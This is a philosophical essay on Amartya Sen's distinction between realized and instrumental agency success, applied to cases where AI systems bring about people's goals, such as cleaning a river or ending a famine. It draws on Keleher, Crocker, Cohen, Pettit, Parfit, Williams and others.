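# Realized and Instrumental Agency Success When AI Achieves People's Goals

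## Sen's two kinds of agency success

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes two kinds of agency success. A person has realized agency success when her goal comes about, whoever or whatever brought it about. She has instrumental agency success when she also played an active part in bringing it about. If she wants a war to end and it ends, she has realized success, but she has instrumental success only if she did something that helped to end it.

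With many everyday goals, people have both kinds of success or neither, because a garden, for example, stays full of weeds until its owner pulls them. Hired help and good luck have always let people reach some goals without bringing them about themselves, and AI systems widen this gap. A person can hand a goal to an AI system that both chooses the steps and takes them. She can then have a great deal of realized success and hardly any instrumental success, and it is not obvious whether she has lost anything. Sen drew the distinction in a 1992 book about inequality, for reasons unrelated to machines.

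### Agency and well-being, achievement and freedom

The distinction belongs to the capability approach, a way of judging how well people's lives are going that Sen developed in the 1980s. Its users look at what people are able to do and be, and treat what people own or how satisfied they feel as indirect evidence at best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* repeats Sen's example of a bicycle, which gives no transport to a person without legs, even if she happens to find it delightful. Feelings can also mislead when people stop wanting what they never expect to get. People who have been very sick for a long time, for example, may sincerely report that their health is fine.

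Even a perfect measure of how well a person's own life is going would miss how well the other things she cares about are going. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, describes a volunteer who works late into the evening at a homeless shelter and comes home tired and anxious. Her well-being has fallen, but she has done what she thinks worth doing. Measuring only her well-being would make the evening look like a loss, while measuring only her success in her goals would hide that she is wearing herself out. Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on the same person, "neither of which can subsume the other". He thinks that the two affect each other, and that in an integrated person success or failure as an agent will probably affect her well-being, but this doesn't make her well-being a measure of her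 agency.

An agency goal is anything a person values and aims at on reflection, whether or not it benefits her. Sen's readers disagree about how much this includes. The philosopher Lori Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, gives examples that range from being well-nourished and owning a sports car to protecting the environment and the demise of one's enemies. Her main restriction is that the person must have chosen the goal autonomously and not simply adopted someone else's. On Alkire's stricter reading, people must both value the goals and have reason to value them, so a murderous aim would hardly qualify. She admits that a concept of agency that excludes evil aims doesn't help in analysing oppression or theft. Both readings include goals such as peace or clean water.

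Sen's other distinction is between achievement and freedom. Two people may be equally undernourished, one because she is fasting and the other because she is starving. The main difference between them is that the woman who is fasting could eat, and a description of their nutrition alone would omit this.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four concepts, and the shelter volunteer can serve as the example for all of them:

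- Well-being achievement is the quality of the life she is actually living. Tonight she is well fed, tired and anxious.
- Well-being freedom is her opportunity to live well. Sen's name for it is capability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains as the doings and beings that people can achieve if they so choose. She could have stayed at home and slept.
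- Agency achievement is the realization of the goals she has chosen and has reason to pursue. The shelter had a bed for everyone who came.
- Agency freedom is her freedom to bring about what she values. The city lets private citizens run a shelter and her evenings are her own, and both would be true even if she spent those evenings at the cinema.

In *Agency, functioning, and capability*, Crocker (2009) calls the distinction between agency and well-being fundamental to Sen's ethics and often neglected. Realized and instrumental success are both forms of agency achievement, so neither implies that the person is better off.

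### The two definitions

In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen (1992) describes a person's agency achievement as her success in pursuing "the totality of her considered goals and objectives". "Considered" excludes passing whims, and "totality" includes goals that have nothing to do with her own comfort. Sen distinguishes two kinds of success. Realized success covers any of her goals that come about, whatever part she played. Instrumental success covers only the goals she helped bring about.

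Keleher illustrates this with two unrelated conflicts. A woman wants the violence to end in countries A and B, but she is involved only in A's peace process. If both conflicts end, she has realized success in both countries and instrumental success only in A.

Realized success requires only that a person's goal comes about. Instrumental success also requires that she played an active part in bringing it about. Every instrumental success is therefore a realized success, but a goal can also come about without her playing an active part, as in country B.

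Effort alone is therefore not enough for either kind of success. If the woman had negotiated for years and the fighting in country A had gone on, there would have been no peace for P to apply to. On the natural reading, P also concerns this particular result. Suppose both armies in country A had run out of money and stopped fighting on the same day they would have without any talks. Although she had worked hard for peace and peace had come, it would be doubtful that she had helped bring it about.

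Realized success requires very little in comparison. In another of Keleher's examples, Alex wants chocolate cake and Bailey bakes one. Under Sen's definition, Alex has realized success even if Bailey picked up the wrong cake mix, or baked the cake out of spite, believing that Alex is on a diet and will break it. Keleher regards this as a flaw and denies that such windfalls are achievements of Alex's agency, since only Bailey exercised any agency.

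A person's action also doesn't count as an agency achievement if someone forces her to do it. Keleher imagines a voter who intends to vote for Candidate X, but is forced to do so by armed supporters of Candidate X at the polling station. She marks the ballot herself and her goal comes about, but Keleher, following Sen's later work, doesn't count the vote as an agency achievement. Sen distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is about what a person is able to achieve, from the process aspect, which is about how the achievement comes about, and the gunmen have violated the process aspect.

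### Effective freedom and control

People get much of what they want through others acting on their behalf, rather than by luck or their own actions. A person has what Sen calls effective freedom when those who operate the controls systematically do what she would choose, and do it because she would choose it. Keleher breaks this into three conditions: the person's objective is achieved, those at the controls act in line with what she would have chosen, and they act that way for that reason. In Keleher's example, the executors of a man's will bury him in the family plot and pay for a cousin's education because that is what he wanted. Bailey's mistaken cake fails the last condition. So does a politician who works for peace only because she holds shares in an oil company that will profit from it, even though the voters who wanted peace get it. Those who act may have other motives, as long as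 the person's wish is one of them.

Control means making the decisions and operating the controls oneself. As Alkire presents Sen's account, a person can have control and still fail, because control concerns who runs the procedure, not how it turns out. More control is not always better. Keleher has no wish to decide which truck collects her letters or which airport they pass through, and Sen warns that people who count every such option as a gain in freedom overlook the loss of a "peaceful and unbothered life". But comfort without control can be precarious. Keleher describes a woman who has a nice house and plenty to eat, but who is not allowed to choose her own clothes or invite a guest to dinner, and who may lose the house when her husband dies. She lacks control, and she also lacks effective freedom over her clothes and guests, because nobody is acting on what she would choose.

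Some goals cannot be controlled by each person individually. One person cannot, for example, make a town's air or water clean for herself alone. In a passage that Alkire quotes, Sen says that effective power over such things may have to mean what "all, or nearly all, members of the group would have chosen". He also counts the eradication of malaria as a gain in freedom for the people who live in the area, even though it gives them no new option.

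Sen regards effective freedom as closely related to realized agency success. Keleher thinks they are significantly different, and on this point she is right, because coincidence can produce realized success but not effective freedom. She is less sure what happens to effective freedom when an attempt fails. If Bailey sets out to bake the cake because Alex wants it and the cake burns, Alex has no realized success, and Keleher says only that Alex's effective freedom has "perhaps" grown.

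### The river

Suppose a resident of a town with a polluted river wants the river clean. She has thought about it, and she would want it even if she never swam there. Here are four ways she might get her wish.

1. The plant. An AI system runs the factory upstream. It finds that recovering chemicals from the waste water costs less than discharging them, and it changes the process to cut costs. The river clears.
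2. The public agency. An AI-run environmental agency cleans the river because the residents want it clean. The agency's evidence of what they want comes from surveys, none of which she answered.
3. The delegated cleanup. She tells her own AI agent to get the river cleaned and does nothing more. The agent traces the source of the pollution, files the complaints, raises the money and hires the contractors.
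4. The campaign. She leads a residents' campaign. She picks its targets, recruits her neighbours and speaks at council meetings, while an AI system drafts the letters. The council gives way and pays for the cleanup.

| Case | Realized agency success | Effective freedom | Instrumental agency success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The plant | Yes | No | No |
| 2. The public agency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. The delegated cleanup | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
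| 4. The campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The realized success column is the same in every row because the river is clean in every case. The other two columns depend on why the river is clean and on what she did.

The plant and the public agency differ in what they would have done if the residents had wanted something else. The plant would have recovered its chemicals whatever the residents wanted, and it would have gone on polluting if the price of those chemicals had dropped. The agency would have spent its budget elsewhere. The same test can be used when an AI system is in control. The system acts because of what the residents want if its actions depend reliably on what they would choose, whether or not it has motives. The resident still has no instrumental success in the agency's case, because the agency would have acted the same way if she had been living abroad.

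The campaign is a clear case of instrumental success, because she made the decisions and did most of the persuading. The help with the letters doesn't change that, just as a secretary's help wouldn't have. She also has effective freedom, because the council acted on what she and her neighbours asked for. If the campaign had instead brought in fines so heavy that the factory stopped discharging waste to save money, she would still have played an active part, but the factory's managers would have been responding to their costs rather than her wishes. So instrumental success can occur without effective freedom, and the agency's case shows that effective freedom can occur without instrumental success. Keleher ranks the concepts by how robust an empowerment each one reflects, with control at the top, then instrumental success, effective freedom and realized success. The ranking is reasonable,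 but a higher-ranked concept does not always include the ones below it.

The delegated cleanup is harder to classify. It could count as instrumental success, because the agent would have done nothing about the river without the resident's instruction, and Keleher's own summary of instrumental success requires only that a person play "some role". But in Keleher's peace examples, citizens have instrumental success when they start a campaign or actively lobby politicians for peace. When their representative makes peace because they want it, they have effective freedom, even if they told the representative directly what they wanted. By that standard, telling someone what you want and leaving the rest to them does not count as taking part in the achievement. The resident's instruction required about as little effort as the message to the representative, but, as with the campaign, nothing would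 have happened without it.

All of the entries in the table also rest on the assumption that the resident wants only a clean river. This is an outcome-only goal, which the end result fully meets, whoever produces it. Her neighbour may want something different. He thinks that the townspeople fouled the river and that they, himself included, ought to be the ones who clean it. This is an own-part goal, because taking part in the work is part of his aim.

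Sen's definition can cover the neighbour's case, because the totality of a person's considered goals includes goals about her own conduct. Alkire quotes Sen as saying that agency is "not tied to any one type of aim". Sen also holds that people should take their own role into account when they judge a situation. He discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim must either watch a bandit kill twenty people or kill one of them himself and so save the rest. Sen writes that onlookers have a straightforward reason to rejoice if Jim kills the one, but Jim has to reckon with having killed someone. Jim has to judge something close to what Sen elsewhere calls a comprehensive outcome, which is the end result together with the process, choices and agents that produced it.

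The neighbour's goal, G, already includes P, his playing a part in the cleanup, so neither the plant nor the public agency can give him realized success, however clean the water. The two kinds of success coincide for him, and the dispute over the delegated cleanup therefore affects the first column of the table as well as the last. If telling an AI agent to clean the river is not playing a part, he has not got what he wanted.

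## The view that the outcome is enough

One answer to the river cases is that the resident has lost nothing in any of them, because she wanted a clean river and she has one. On this view realized success is what matters, and a person's own part in it has value only as a means. The resident was right to campaign if the river would have stayed dirty otherwise, but if an AI system would have cleaned it anyway, she could have spent those evenings with her family. People who hold this view can accept that campaigners sometimes enjoy the work or learn from it, but they count the pleasure and the lessons as extra results, which she might also have got from another activity.

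### Ending a famine

The view is most persuasive when the goal is to meet other people's urgent needs. Suppose a relief worker has spent years trying to end a famine and must choose between two plans. If she lets an AI system run the food convoys and goes home, the famine will end in March. If she runs the convoys herself, with the system advising her, it will end in June, and many people will die who would have lived under the first plan. If she chooses the second plan so that she can take part in ending the famine, she puts her own role ahead of their lives. Now suppose the famine would end in March under both plans. Her preference for running the convoys no longer harms anyone, but it still seems to be about herself, since it makes no difference to anyone who is hungry.

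Bernard Williams discusses a fault of this kind in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay from his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*. He considers people who refuse to do something terrible even though refusing will lead to a worse result. Jim would be such a person if he refused to kill one captive and all twenty then died. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they do overall, might complain that Jim had let nineteen more people die to keep his own hands clean.

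Williams thinks the complaint of self-indulgence is fair when someone cares more about being generous or loyal than about the people who need his generosity or loyalty. Choosing the worse result for moral reasons is not enough, because a man who gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty may be rash without being self-indulgent. Williams compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. A generous person takes pleasure in how things will be once he has helped, while a self-indulgent person takes pleasure in the thought that he will have expressed his generosity.

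The relief worker who insists on running the convoys looks rather like the would-be great Tristan. If she cared only about the hungry, she would simply be glad to hear that the famine had ended without her. But Williams points out that utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, when they care more about their image of themselves as benefactors than about anyone they benefit. So the relief worker could step aside and still be self-indulgent, if she then spent her time admiring her own humility.

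Williams doesn't think Jim would be guilty merely because he refused. People often explain such refusals by appealing to integrity, which can make it sound as if the person is protecting his own character. Williams replies that integrity is not a motive. Someone with integrity acts on what he cares about most deeply, and thinks about that, not about his integrity. Williams makes a similar point about the thought "not through me", which people have when they accept that others will do evil but refuse to do it themselves. People who think this may have different reasons for refusing. One may be afraid of moral contamination, which in some cases is a kind of cowardice, while another may have a much better reason, such as horror at killing an innocent man.

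All of these cases are refusals to do harm, but nobody is asking the relief worker to do anything terrible. If she steps aside, the convoys arrive, so the charge of self-indulgence is harder for her to answer than for Jim. But what Williams says about "not through me" also applies to "through me", because we can't tell from those words why she wants to do the work herself. Suppose she was once the minister who sold off the country's grain reserves, and she wants to make amends to the people she left hungry. She is thinking about them and what she did to them, so she isn't just protecting her self-image. Even so, she should choose March over June, because she owes them food first. When other people's lives are at stake, she shouldn't accept a worse result in order to have a part in it. But her part may still be worth something when the result is the same, and then whether she is being self-indulgent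 depends on her reasons.

### Benefits that come through other people

Most of what people value already reaches them through other people's work. Few city dwellers have done anything to bring clean water to their taps, and they don't seem any worse off for it. In *Equality of What?*, published in the same 1993 volume as Sen's reply, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that Sen neglects such benefits. Sen emphasizes what people are able to do, and Cohen thinks this commits him to an "athletic" picture of the person, in which people live well only by getting good things through their own activity. Babies are a counterexample, since they are nourished by food that others give them. Adults can get nourishment from a drip, and health from sunlight or from living in a place without malaria. Cohen uses "midfare" to mean what goods do for people, whether or not they take part. It includes more than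 pleasure, since parents feed babies to nourish them and not only to keep them contented.

In a later review, *Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, Cohen (1994) makes the point in terms very close to Sen's two kinds of success. He finds two values in the successful exercise of freedom: the world conforms to my will, and I am the one who makes it do so. He adds that it sometimes doesn't matter much who achieved the result. This supports the outcome view more than the baby and the drip do, because it concerns agency. A baby has no considered goals, so feeding her improves her well-being without giving her any agency success. But Cohen's claim is modest, because a person's own part could still matter a great deal in other cases.

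Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended" and that words such as "achieving" had misled Cohen. Other people's choices can help a person live as she would like. For example, Sen doesn't want to be mugged, and the police serve his liberty by preventing street crime, even though they, rather than he, exercise the control.

Sen takes the same view in *Inequality Reexamined*, where he counts the end of malaria as a gain in freedom. A villager may have done nothing to end the disease, but once it is gone she can live as she would have chosen to. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, quotes Serena Olsaretti, who thinks it implausible that people should have control over whether there is malaria around them instead of simply being rid of it. Cohen welcomes such benefits and objects only to calling them freedom, which for him means genuine control over one's life. People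 who hold the outcome view don't need to settle whether "freedom" is the right word, because the villager is healthy either way.

Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defends Sen by distinguishing two ways a person can settle what happens. She has decisive choice when her picking an option determines the result. She has decisive preference when the result depends on what she would pick, even if she never gets to pick. One of Sen's examples is an unconscious patient who prefers to avoid a certain treatment. The doctors respect this preference, although they think that doing so lowers the patient's chances of recovery. The patient does nothing and still determines what the doctors do. Pettit thinks that Sen's idea of freedom requires only decisive preference, so Sen isn't asking people to live like health-conscious holidaymakers who never lounge about.

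Pettit sees something similar in democracies, where a citizen may have influence without doing anything. Politicians may respect her preferences because they fear how people like her will react, because campaigners are pressing for what she also wants, or because the politicians themselves will have to live under the laws they make.

Pettit therefore agrees with the outcome view that people need not be active, but he doesn't agree that the result is enough. Suppose a woman prefers A to B and gets A. Her preference is decisive only if she would have got B had she preferred B. Without this condition, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit adds that her preference's being decisive must not depend on anyone's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on food centres, excellent teachers, cheap helicopter travel and treatment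 at the best foreign hospitals for his poor subjects. They can use all this or ignore it. But they have it only while he is in the mood, so Pettit thinks they have good prospects but not the freedom that Sen cares about.

An outcome theorist will say that the trouble with this arrangement is the risk that the ruler will lose interest and the schools will close. Pettit tries to block this reply by supposing that the ruler will very probably stay generous, and he thinks that something is still missing. Whether readers agree may depend on how firmly they can imagine such a reliable ruler. Pettit's other version of the story is more convincing. In it, the subjects secure their benefits by constantly flattering the ruler and his favourites. Most people would find this grovelling repellent even if the schools never closed, but an outcome theorist can also count it as a bad result.

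An AI company can usefully be compared to Pettit's ruler. If a company promises that its systems will cure a disease, it promises realized success to everyone who wants the disease gone, but it does not promise patients any instrumental success. If it promises that its systems will help scientists find a cure, it also offers instrumental success, but only to the scientists. Patients would get the same thing from either promise, and neither would give them effective freedom unless the company was acting on what they wanted.

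Begon finds the same kind of dependence in one of Sen's own cases. Sen does not distinguish between a disabled woman who can go out whenever she likes because volunteers always help her and one who can because her servants have to obey her. Begon thinks the difference matters, because the volunteers may stop coming and the woman they help may have to court their goodwill. In a footnote, Begon suggests replacing the servants with machines to avoid ethical worries about having servants. On Begon's account, a machine that has to obey the woman gives her a more secure freedom than kind volunteers do. An AI system would give her that security if she commanded it herself, but not if a company could switch it off at will.

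Begon replies to Cohen by separating how well a person's life is going from what governments should aim at. Passive benefits can make a life go better, and people may welcome it when the world happens to match their wishes. But a government that brings this about without consulting people treats them as unfit to decide for themselves. Begon applies this even to malaria. Since one villager can't control the mosquitoes without deciding for her neighbours, the people affected should decide together whether to eradicate the disease. Begon addresses this argument only to readers who already value autonomy, so it gives an outcome theorist no independent reason to accept that children will catch malaria while the district deliberates.

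### Choosing to hand a task over

People sometimes give up control on purpose. Begon gives the example of someone who chooses sterilisation, giving up control over whether to have children in order to have other options. Begon doesn't think freedom requires people to keep every kind of control permanently. A milder case is Keleher, who doesn't care which truck collects her letters. The relief worker who lets an AI system run the convoys may want to spend more time with her children or start work on another famine. If her friends insisted that she keep running the convoys for the sake of her agency, they would be overruling a decision she made as an agent.

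This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that delegation always diminishes people, but a poor argument that only the result matters. Suppose a government sterilises a woman without asking her, and she happens to have been planning the operation anyway. She gets what she wanted, and what Sen calls the culmination outcome, the end result considered apart from how it came about, is the same as if she had gone to a clinic of her choice. Yet the government has wronged her. An outcome theorist could answer that the policy is bad because the government will also sterilise women who want children. That explains why the policy is bad, but not why this woman has a complaint.

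If handing a task over is acceptable because the person chose to do so, then her choice matters as well as the culmination outcome. So this argument supports a weaker view, on which a person's part can be as small as a single decision to let someone else act. The argument doesn't apply to the factory that stops polluting the river because doing so saves money, since the resident never handed anything over.

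Begon, borrowing from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, also wants people to make the decision without coercion, with knowledge of the relevant facts and after careful thought. A woman who decides on sterilisation can know exactly what she is giving up, but someone who tells an AI system to deal with whatever comes up cannot know which decisions she is giving away. There is also the separate problem of whether the system's results will keep matching her goals.

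### The stranger who recovers

The outcome view has more trouble with goals that are achieved far away from the people who have them. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger recovered.

Parfit asks what makes a person's life go better for that person. According to what he calls the Unrestricted Theory, it goes better whenever any of her desires comes true. Parfit rejects this theory because it implies that the stranger's recovery was good for him, which he finds implausible. Sen can agree, since Sen does not claim that agency success makes people better off. But Parfit also does not seem to have succeeded in anything. If realized success requires only that something a person wants on reflection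 comes about, he has it anyway, just as Keleher's woman has it when peace comes to country B.

One reply is to limit success to goals that a person pursues. Parfit only had a wish, and he didn't look for a doctor or pay for treatment. Sen's wording suggests this limit, because he describes agency achievement as success in pursuing one's goals. Under this limit, the woman in country B would not have succeeded, because she did nothing. Realized success would still differ from instrumental success, because a goal that someone pursues can come about for other reasons. If the resident had campaigned for years and the factory had then cleaned up to cut costs, she would still have realized success. The delegated cleanup would also count, since telling an AI agent to get the river cleaned is a way of pursuing a clean river.

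But suppose two residents want the river clean equally strongly, and one of them once signed a petition that the council ignored. When the AI-run agency later cleans the river, the limit implies that only the one who signed has succeeded, but a petition that achieved nothing shouldn't make that difference.

Another reply is to limit success to a person's own life. The corresponding theory of well-being, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. This limit is easy to evade, because someone could claim that she wants to be a person in whose lifetime famine ended. Parfit answers this kind of move with an example about Confucius. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

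He then imagines an exile who can never learn what becomes of his children. If the exile only wants their lives to go well and an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for him on the Success Theory. But suppose he had tried to give them a good start in life, and their lives go badly partly because of his mistakes as their parent. Then he has failed at something he wanted very much, and this is bad for him even though he never finds out.

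So Parfit's ignorance can't be what stops the stranger's recovery from being a success of his, since the exile is just as ignorant. The exile is connected to his children's later lives by what he did as a parent. On this reply, success has to be in a person's own life, so getting over malaria can be her success whoever cured her, but the end of a distant famine is her success only if she had something to do with it. This is awkward for the outcome view, because famine relief looked like its best case, where minding who did it seemed self-indulgent.

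An outcome theorist can respond by giving up the claim that the end of the famine is the relief worker's success. The theorist can say that people should end famines for the sake of the hungry, since theirs are the lives that go better in March. Whether the relief worker can also count the famine's end among her own successes matters only to her, and Williams's self-indulgent benefactor cares too much about that. This is probably the most defensible form of the view, but it implies that her wanting the famine to end adds nothing to the reasons for ending it. An AI system that ended a famine nobody had noticed would have done something just as valuable, even though nobody had the goal of ending it.

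## The view that a person must have played a part

Some philosophers think that people succeed as agents only when they have played some part in bringing about their goals. On this view, a woman who hears on the radio that a distant famine has ended may be very glad, but its end is not her success. Some philosophers also argue that it is better to reach a goal by one's own activity than to have someone else reach it. These claims need separate arguments, because someone might agree that a windfall is not her own success and still see no reason to prefer reaching the goal herself.

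### Keleher's cakes

Keleher's objection that Sen counts too much as success rests on a longer series of cakes than the ones that Bailey bakes by mistake or out of spite. Alex always wants chocolate cake, and only what Bailey does changes. Under Sen's definitions, as Keleher reads them, the cases come out like this:

| What Bailey does | Does Alex have realized success? | Does Alex have effective freedom? |
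|---|---|---|
| Bakes the cake because Alex wants it | Yes | Yes |
| Bakes it by coincidence, or uses the wrong cake mix | Yes | No |
| Bakes it to make Alex break a diet | Yes | No |
| Wrongly guesses that Alex would prefer tiramisu, and makes that | No | No |
| Tries to bake it because Alex wants it, and burns it | No | Perhaps |

Keleher's complaint is about the cakes that Alex gets by accident or through spite, not the one that Bailey bakes for Alex's sake. She holds that a result can measure a person's success as an agent only if that person was a "purposive factor" in producing it.

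The spiteful cake is more complicated than the accidental one. Bailey bakes chocolate cake rather than fruit salad because Alex would choose to eat it, so one could argue that Bailey acts on what Alex would choose. But if Alex really is dieting and cares more about her health than about cake, the cake is a temptation, and Bailey is working against what Alex values on reflection. Even Alex's realized success is then doubtful, because Sen's measure covers all of her considered goals. The example works best if Bailey is wrong about the diet. Then Alex gets exactly what she wants from someone who was trying to thwart her, and it would be odd to call that her success.

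Keleher suggests that these windfalls belong under well-being, or under some other kind of achievement. Well-being fits the cake, which Alex enjoys eating, but it isn't a general substitute. Alex might enjoy the tiramisu just as much, and then her well-being has risen although she hasn't got what she was after. Well-being also leaves out some windfalls. News of peace in country B may make a person happier, as Keleher says, but peace might come without the news ever reaching her, just as the stranger recovered without Parfit's knowing. She is then no happier and has done nothing, yet something she cared about has gone as she hoped. Sen calls this realized agency success, and his critics need a term for it too. Keleher more or less supplies one when she grants that such events may be "realizations of her agency objectives" without being exercises of her agency.

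Keleher's ranking, which puts control above instrumental success, effective freedom and realized success, makes sense only as a comparison among people who all got the outcome they wanted. Keleher's example of control is someone who negotiates the cease-fire in country A herself and makes sure that it happens. This negotiator ranks highest partly because she succeeds. If her talks had collapsed, she would still have had control, but it isn't obvious that she would have had more power than citizens whose representatives ended the war for them.

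Those citizens also raise a difficulty for Keleher's argument. She says their agency freedom grows when a representative makes peace on their behalf, even if the representative learned what they wanted from polls they never answered. But she also says a satisfied goal shouldn't count as an agency achievement if it comes about irrespective of any role the person plays, and these citizens played no role. She could answer that their wishes guided the representative, so the citizens were purposive factors without doing anything. In that case, though, a success differs from a windfall in that someone paid attention to what the person wanted, and she need not have played any part.

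### Crocker's four conditions

Crocker avoids this difficulty by requiring the person to act, though he did not always insist on this. Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, sets out Sen's position without objecting to it. On this view, a person's agency freedom grows if someone else ends a famine that afflicts her, since she would have helped to end it herself if she could. It also grows if her senator votes against a nominee for attorney general and she would have voted the same way.

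Crocker had rejected this by the time of his book *Ethics of Global Development* (2008). Bellido Flores (2024), in *Las nociones de agencia, bienestar y libertad*, quotes the argument at length. Crocker imagines going to a café where the chef happens to have made his favourite meal. Crocker would have cooked the same meal at home, but he concludes that he had no agency in preparing this one because he did not cook it. He then changes the case so that the chef knows his tastes and makes the meal for him before he arrives. Crocker's preference is now one of the causes of the meal, and by Keleher's standard he has effective freedom. He still denies that he is an agent in its preparation, because he neither intended to prepare it nor did anything towards preparing it. He writes that what he would have done is "not actual agency".

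On Crocker's account, a person is an agent with respect to an action when she meets four conditions:

1. She decides for herself to do it, and nobody and nothing forces the decision on her.
2. She bases the decision on reasons, such as a goal that she is pursuing.
3. She performs the action or has a role in performing it.
4. She thereby brings about a change in the world, or contributes to one.

She has more agency the more fully she meets the conditions. Crocker thinks agency is a large enough subject to need its own treatment alongside capability, and he is the main author of the half of *Capability and Agency* (Robeyns and Crocker 2009) that covers the nature and value of agency.

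Since the conditions apply to one action at a time, Crocker can be an agent in ordering and eating his dinner without being an agent in cooking it. The voter at gunpoint fails the first condition, although she marks the ballot with her own hand. The man whose executors carry out his will meets the conditions fairly well, because he thought about what he wanted and wrote it down, which led to the burial. Citizens whose representative guesses their wishes from polls they didn't answer fail the conditions because they have done nothing, although they would have passed Keleher's test.

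Crocker accepts that a person's part can be small. When his wife cooks dinner, he is an agent in an indirect and rather remote way if he chops the onions, changes a fuse, or keeps from distracting her. Citizens exercise indirect agency through a senator if they have influenced her vote, for instance because she knows what they elected her to do and that she will lose their support if she does otherwise. Crocker quotes the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who wants to make such agency less indirect, for example by having representatives and constituents deliberate together between elections.

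The example of not distracting the cook sets a very low bar for taking part. If leaving a cook alone is a way of taking part in dinner, then a resident who deliberately keeps out of the way of the agency cleaning her river takes part in the cleanup. Crocker says that effects express agency only when people produce them "consciously, on purpose, and for a purpose", but the resident kept out of the way on purpose and because she wanted the river clean. So whether someone played a part tells us rather little, and we learn more by asking how much she did and how much depended on it. These differences in degree also make work that people share with an AI system hard to classify.

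Bellido Flores requires more than Crocker's minimum. She imagines a government that bans cigarettes because it assumes that most citizens would want a ban. Everyone who wanted the ban, including some smokers, now has realized success. They don't have instrumental success, because she thinks that requires people to achieve the goal themselves or at least to play an important role. Like Crocker, she denies that people are agents of a policy that they merely receive. To be agents of the ban, they would have had to make up their own minds about it and promote it through democratic procedures. The smokers who opposed the ban have neither kind of success, since a government that guesses what its citizens want may guess wrong about some of them.

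Crocker says that getting what one wants is very important, and that other people can realize our goals when we have had no role at all. He calls the result a "realized goal" and keeps the word "agency" for cases in which the person played a part. He doesn't claim that the contented non-smokers have lost anything. To show that people should mind having had no part, he would need an argument about value.

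### What a person's own part might be worth

Two smokers both want to stop. The first quits on her fifth attempt, and the second stops because a ban has ended the sale of cigarettes. A year later they are equally healthy and equally glad not to smoke. If the first has something that the second lacks, it must come from how she stopped.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that people's well-being depends largely on how well they succeed in the worthwhile goals they pursue, including relationships and commitments as well as projects. He thinks a livestock farmer who looks after his farm has a more successful life than someone who spends all his time gambling, even if the gambler is good at it. If well-being consists largely of successful activity, the smoker who quit has a little more of it. But Raz also describes an autonomous person as part author of his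 own life, and authorship mostly means making decisions. A smoker who campaigns for the ban because she knows she will never stop otherwise has also shaped her own life, even though customs officers enforce the ban. So Raz's idea of authorship gives people a stronger reason to make their own decisions than to carry them out themselves.

Simon Keller drops the requirement that goals be worthwhile. In "Welfare and the Achievement of Goals" (2004) he argues that achieving a goal makes a person's life go better in one respect, even if the goal is foolish or immoral. A person achieves a goal, in his sense, only if their own efforts bring it about. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover but did not achieve it, which would explain why he gains nothing from the recovery. The drawback is that a man who ruins his health to win a stupid bet is better off in one respect for having won it, though Keller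 can add that the man is much worse off in others. Readers who can't see any benefit in winning the bet will prefer Raz's version.

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. A process is difficult if it takes a lot of effort, and competent if the person understands well enough what she is doing, which rules out lucky accidents. Giving up cigarettes after four failed attempts easily meets this definition. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable largely because people exercise their will and reason in them, so an achievement can be worth something even if its product isn't worth much.

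Much instrumental success does not qualify. If a petition helps to end a war, everyone who signed it played an active part in ending the war, but signing a petition is easy. So is getting a letter to another continent by posting it. If Bradford is right about the source of the value, playing a part has little value unless the part was demanding and the person knew what she was doing.

A defender of the outcome view will ask whether the smoker should have wanted quitting to be so hard. If a safe pill had removed the craving, most smokers would have taken it, and a doctor who withheld it so that his patients could achieve something would be cruel. The objection is a good one. We can admire the struggle afterwards, but that doesn't justify refusing an easier way out. Some kinds of help also leave a person more to do than others. Crocker (2008), in *The Capability Approach and Deliberative Democracy*,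 distinguishes help that supports a person's agency, so that he can help himself, from help that makes him a passive recipient. Unlike the ban, a counsellor who teaches a smoker to sit through a craving still leaves the quitting to her.

Nobody who wants to run a marathon would accept a lift to the finish, because the goal includes running the race oneself. The example makes the objection look weaker, but it can't show that a person's part adds anything when their goal doesn't include it.

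Peace in country A is a fairer test, because people don't choose to end a war for the challenge. Suppose two women want the war to end and neither minds who ends it. One of them spends ten years on the talks, and her work helps to end it. The other has a job and small children and reads about the treaty in the newspaper. Looking back, most people would say that the negotiator's life has something the other's lacks.

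An outcome theorist can explain some of this. If the war would have gone on without the negotiator, she saved lives, and her part was valuable as a means. That explanation fails if an equally good colleague was ready to take her place and the war would have ended on the same day, because peace then didn't depend on her. Still, she did the work, and it seems natural to count the peace among the things she did with her life, just as a surgeon has saved a patient even if the surgeon next door could have operated equally well. This is probably the best evidence that a person's own part can be worth something apart from its results.

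It is much less clear that the negotiator is better off for it. The ten years may have ruined her sleep and ended her marriage. Raz and Keller count success towards a person's well-being, so they have to weigh the benefit of her success against those losses. Sen, who keeps agency and well-being apart, can say that she did something worth doing and suffered for it. His claim is safer because it doesn't require showing that the treaty did her good.

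How much people care about doing something themselves also varies from one goal to another. Crocker quotes a passage in which Sen imagines a diner who asks a companion to choose his meal, because the companion knows the restaurant and what he likes. Sen contrasts him with a person who wants to speak for herself, even though she admits that someone else could express her views much better. Neither is being unreasonable, and the speaker's preference doesn't show that the diner has missed out on something.

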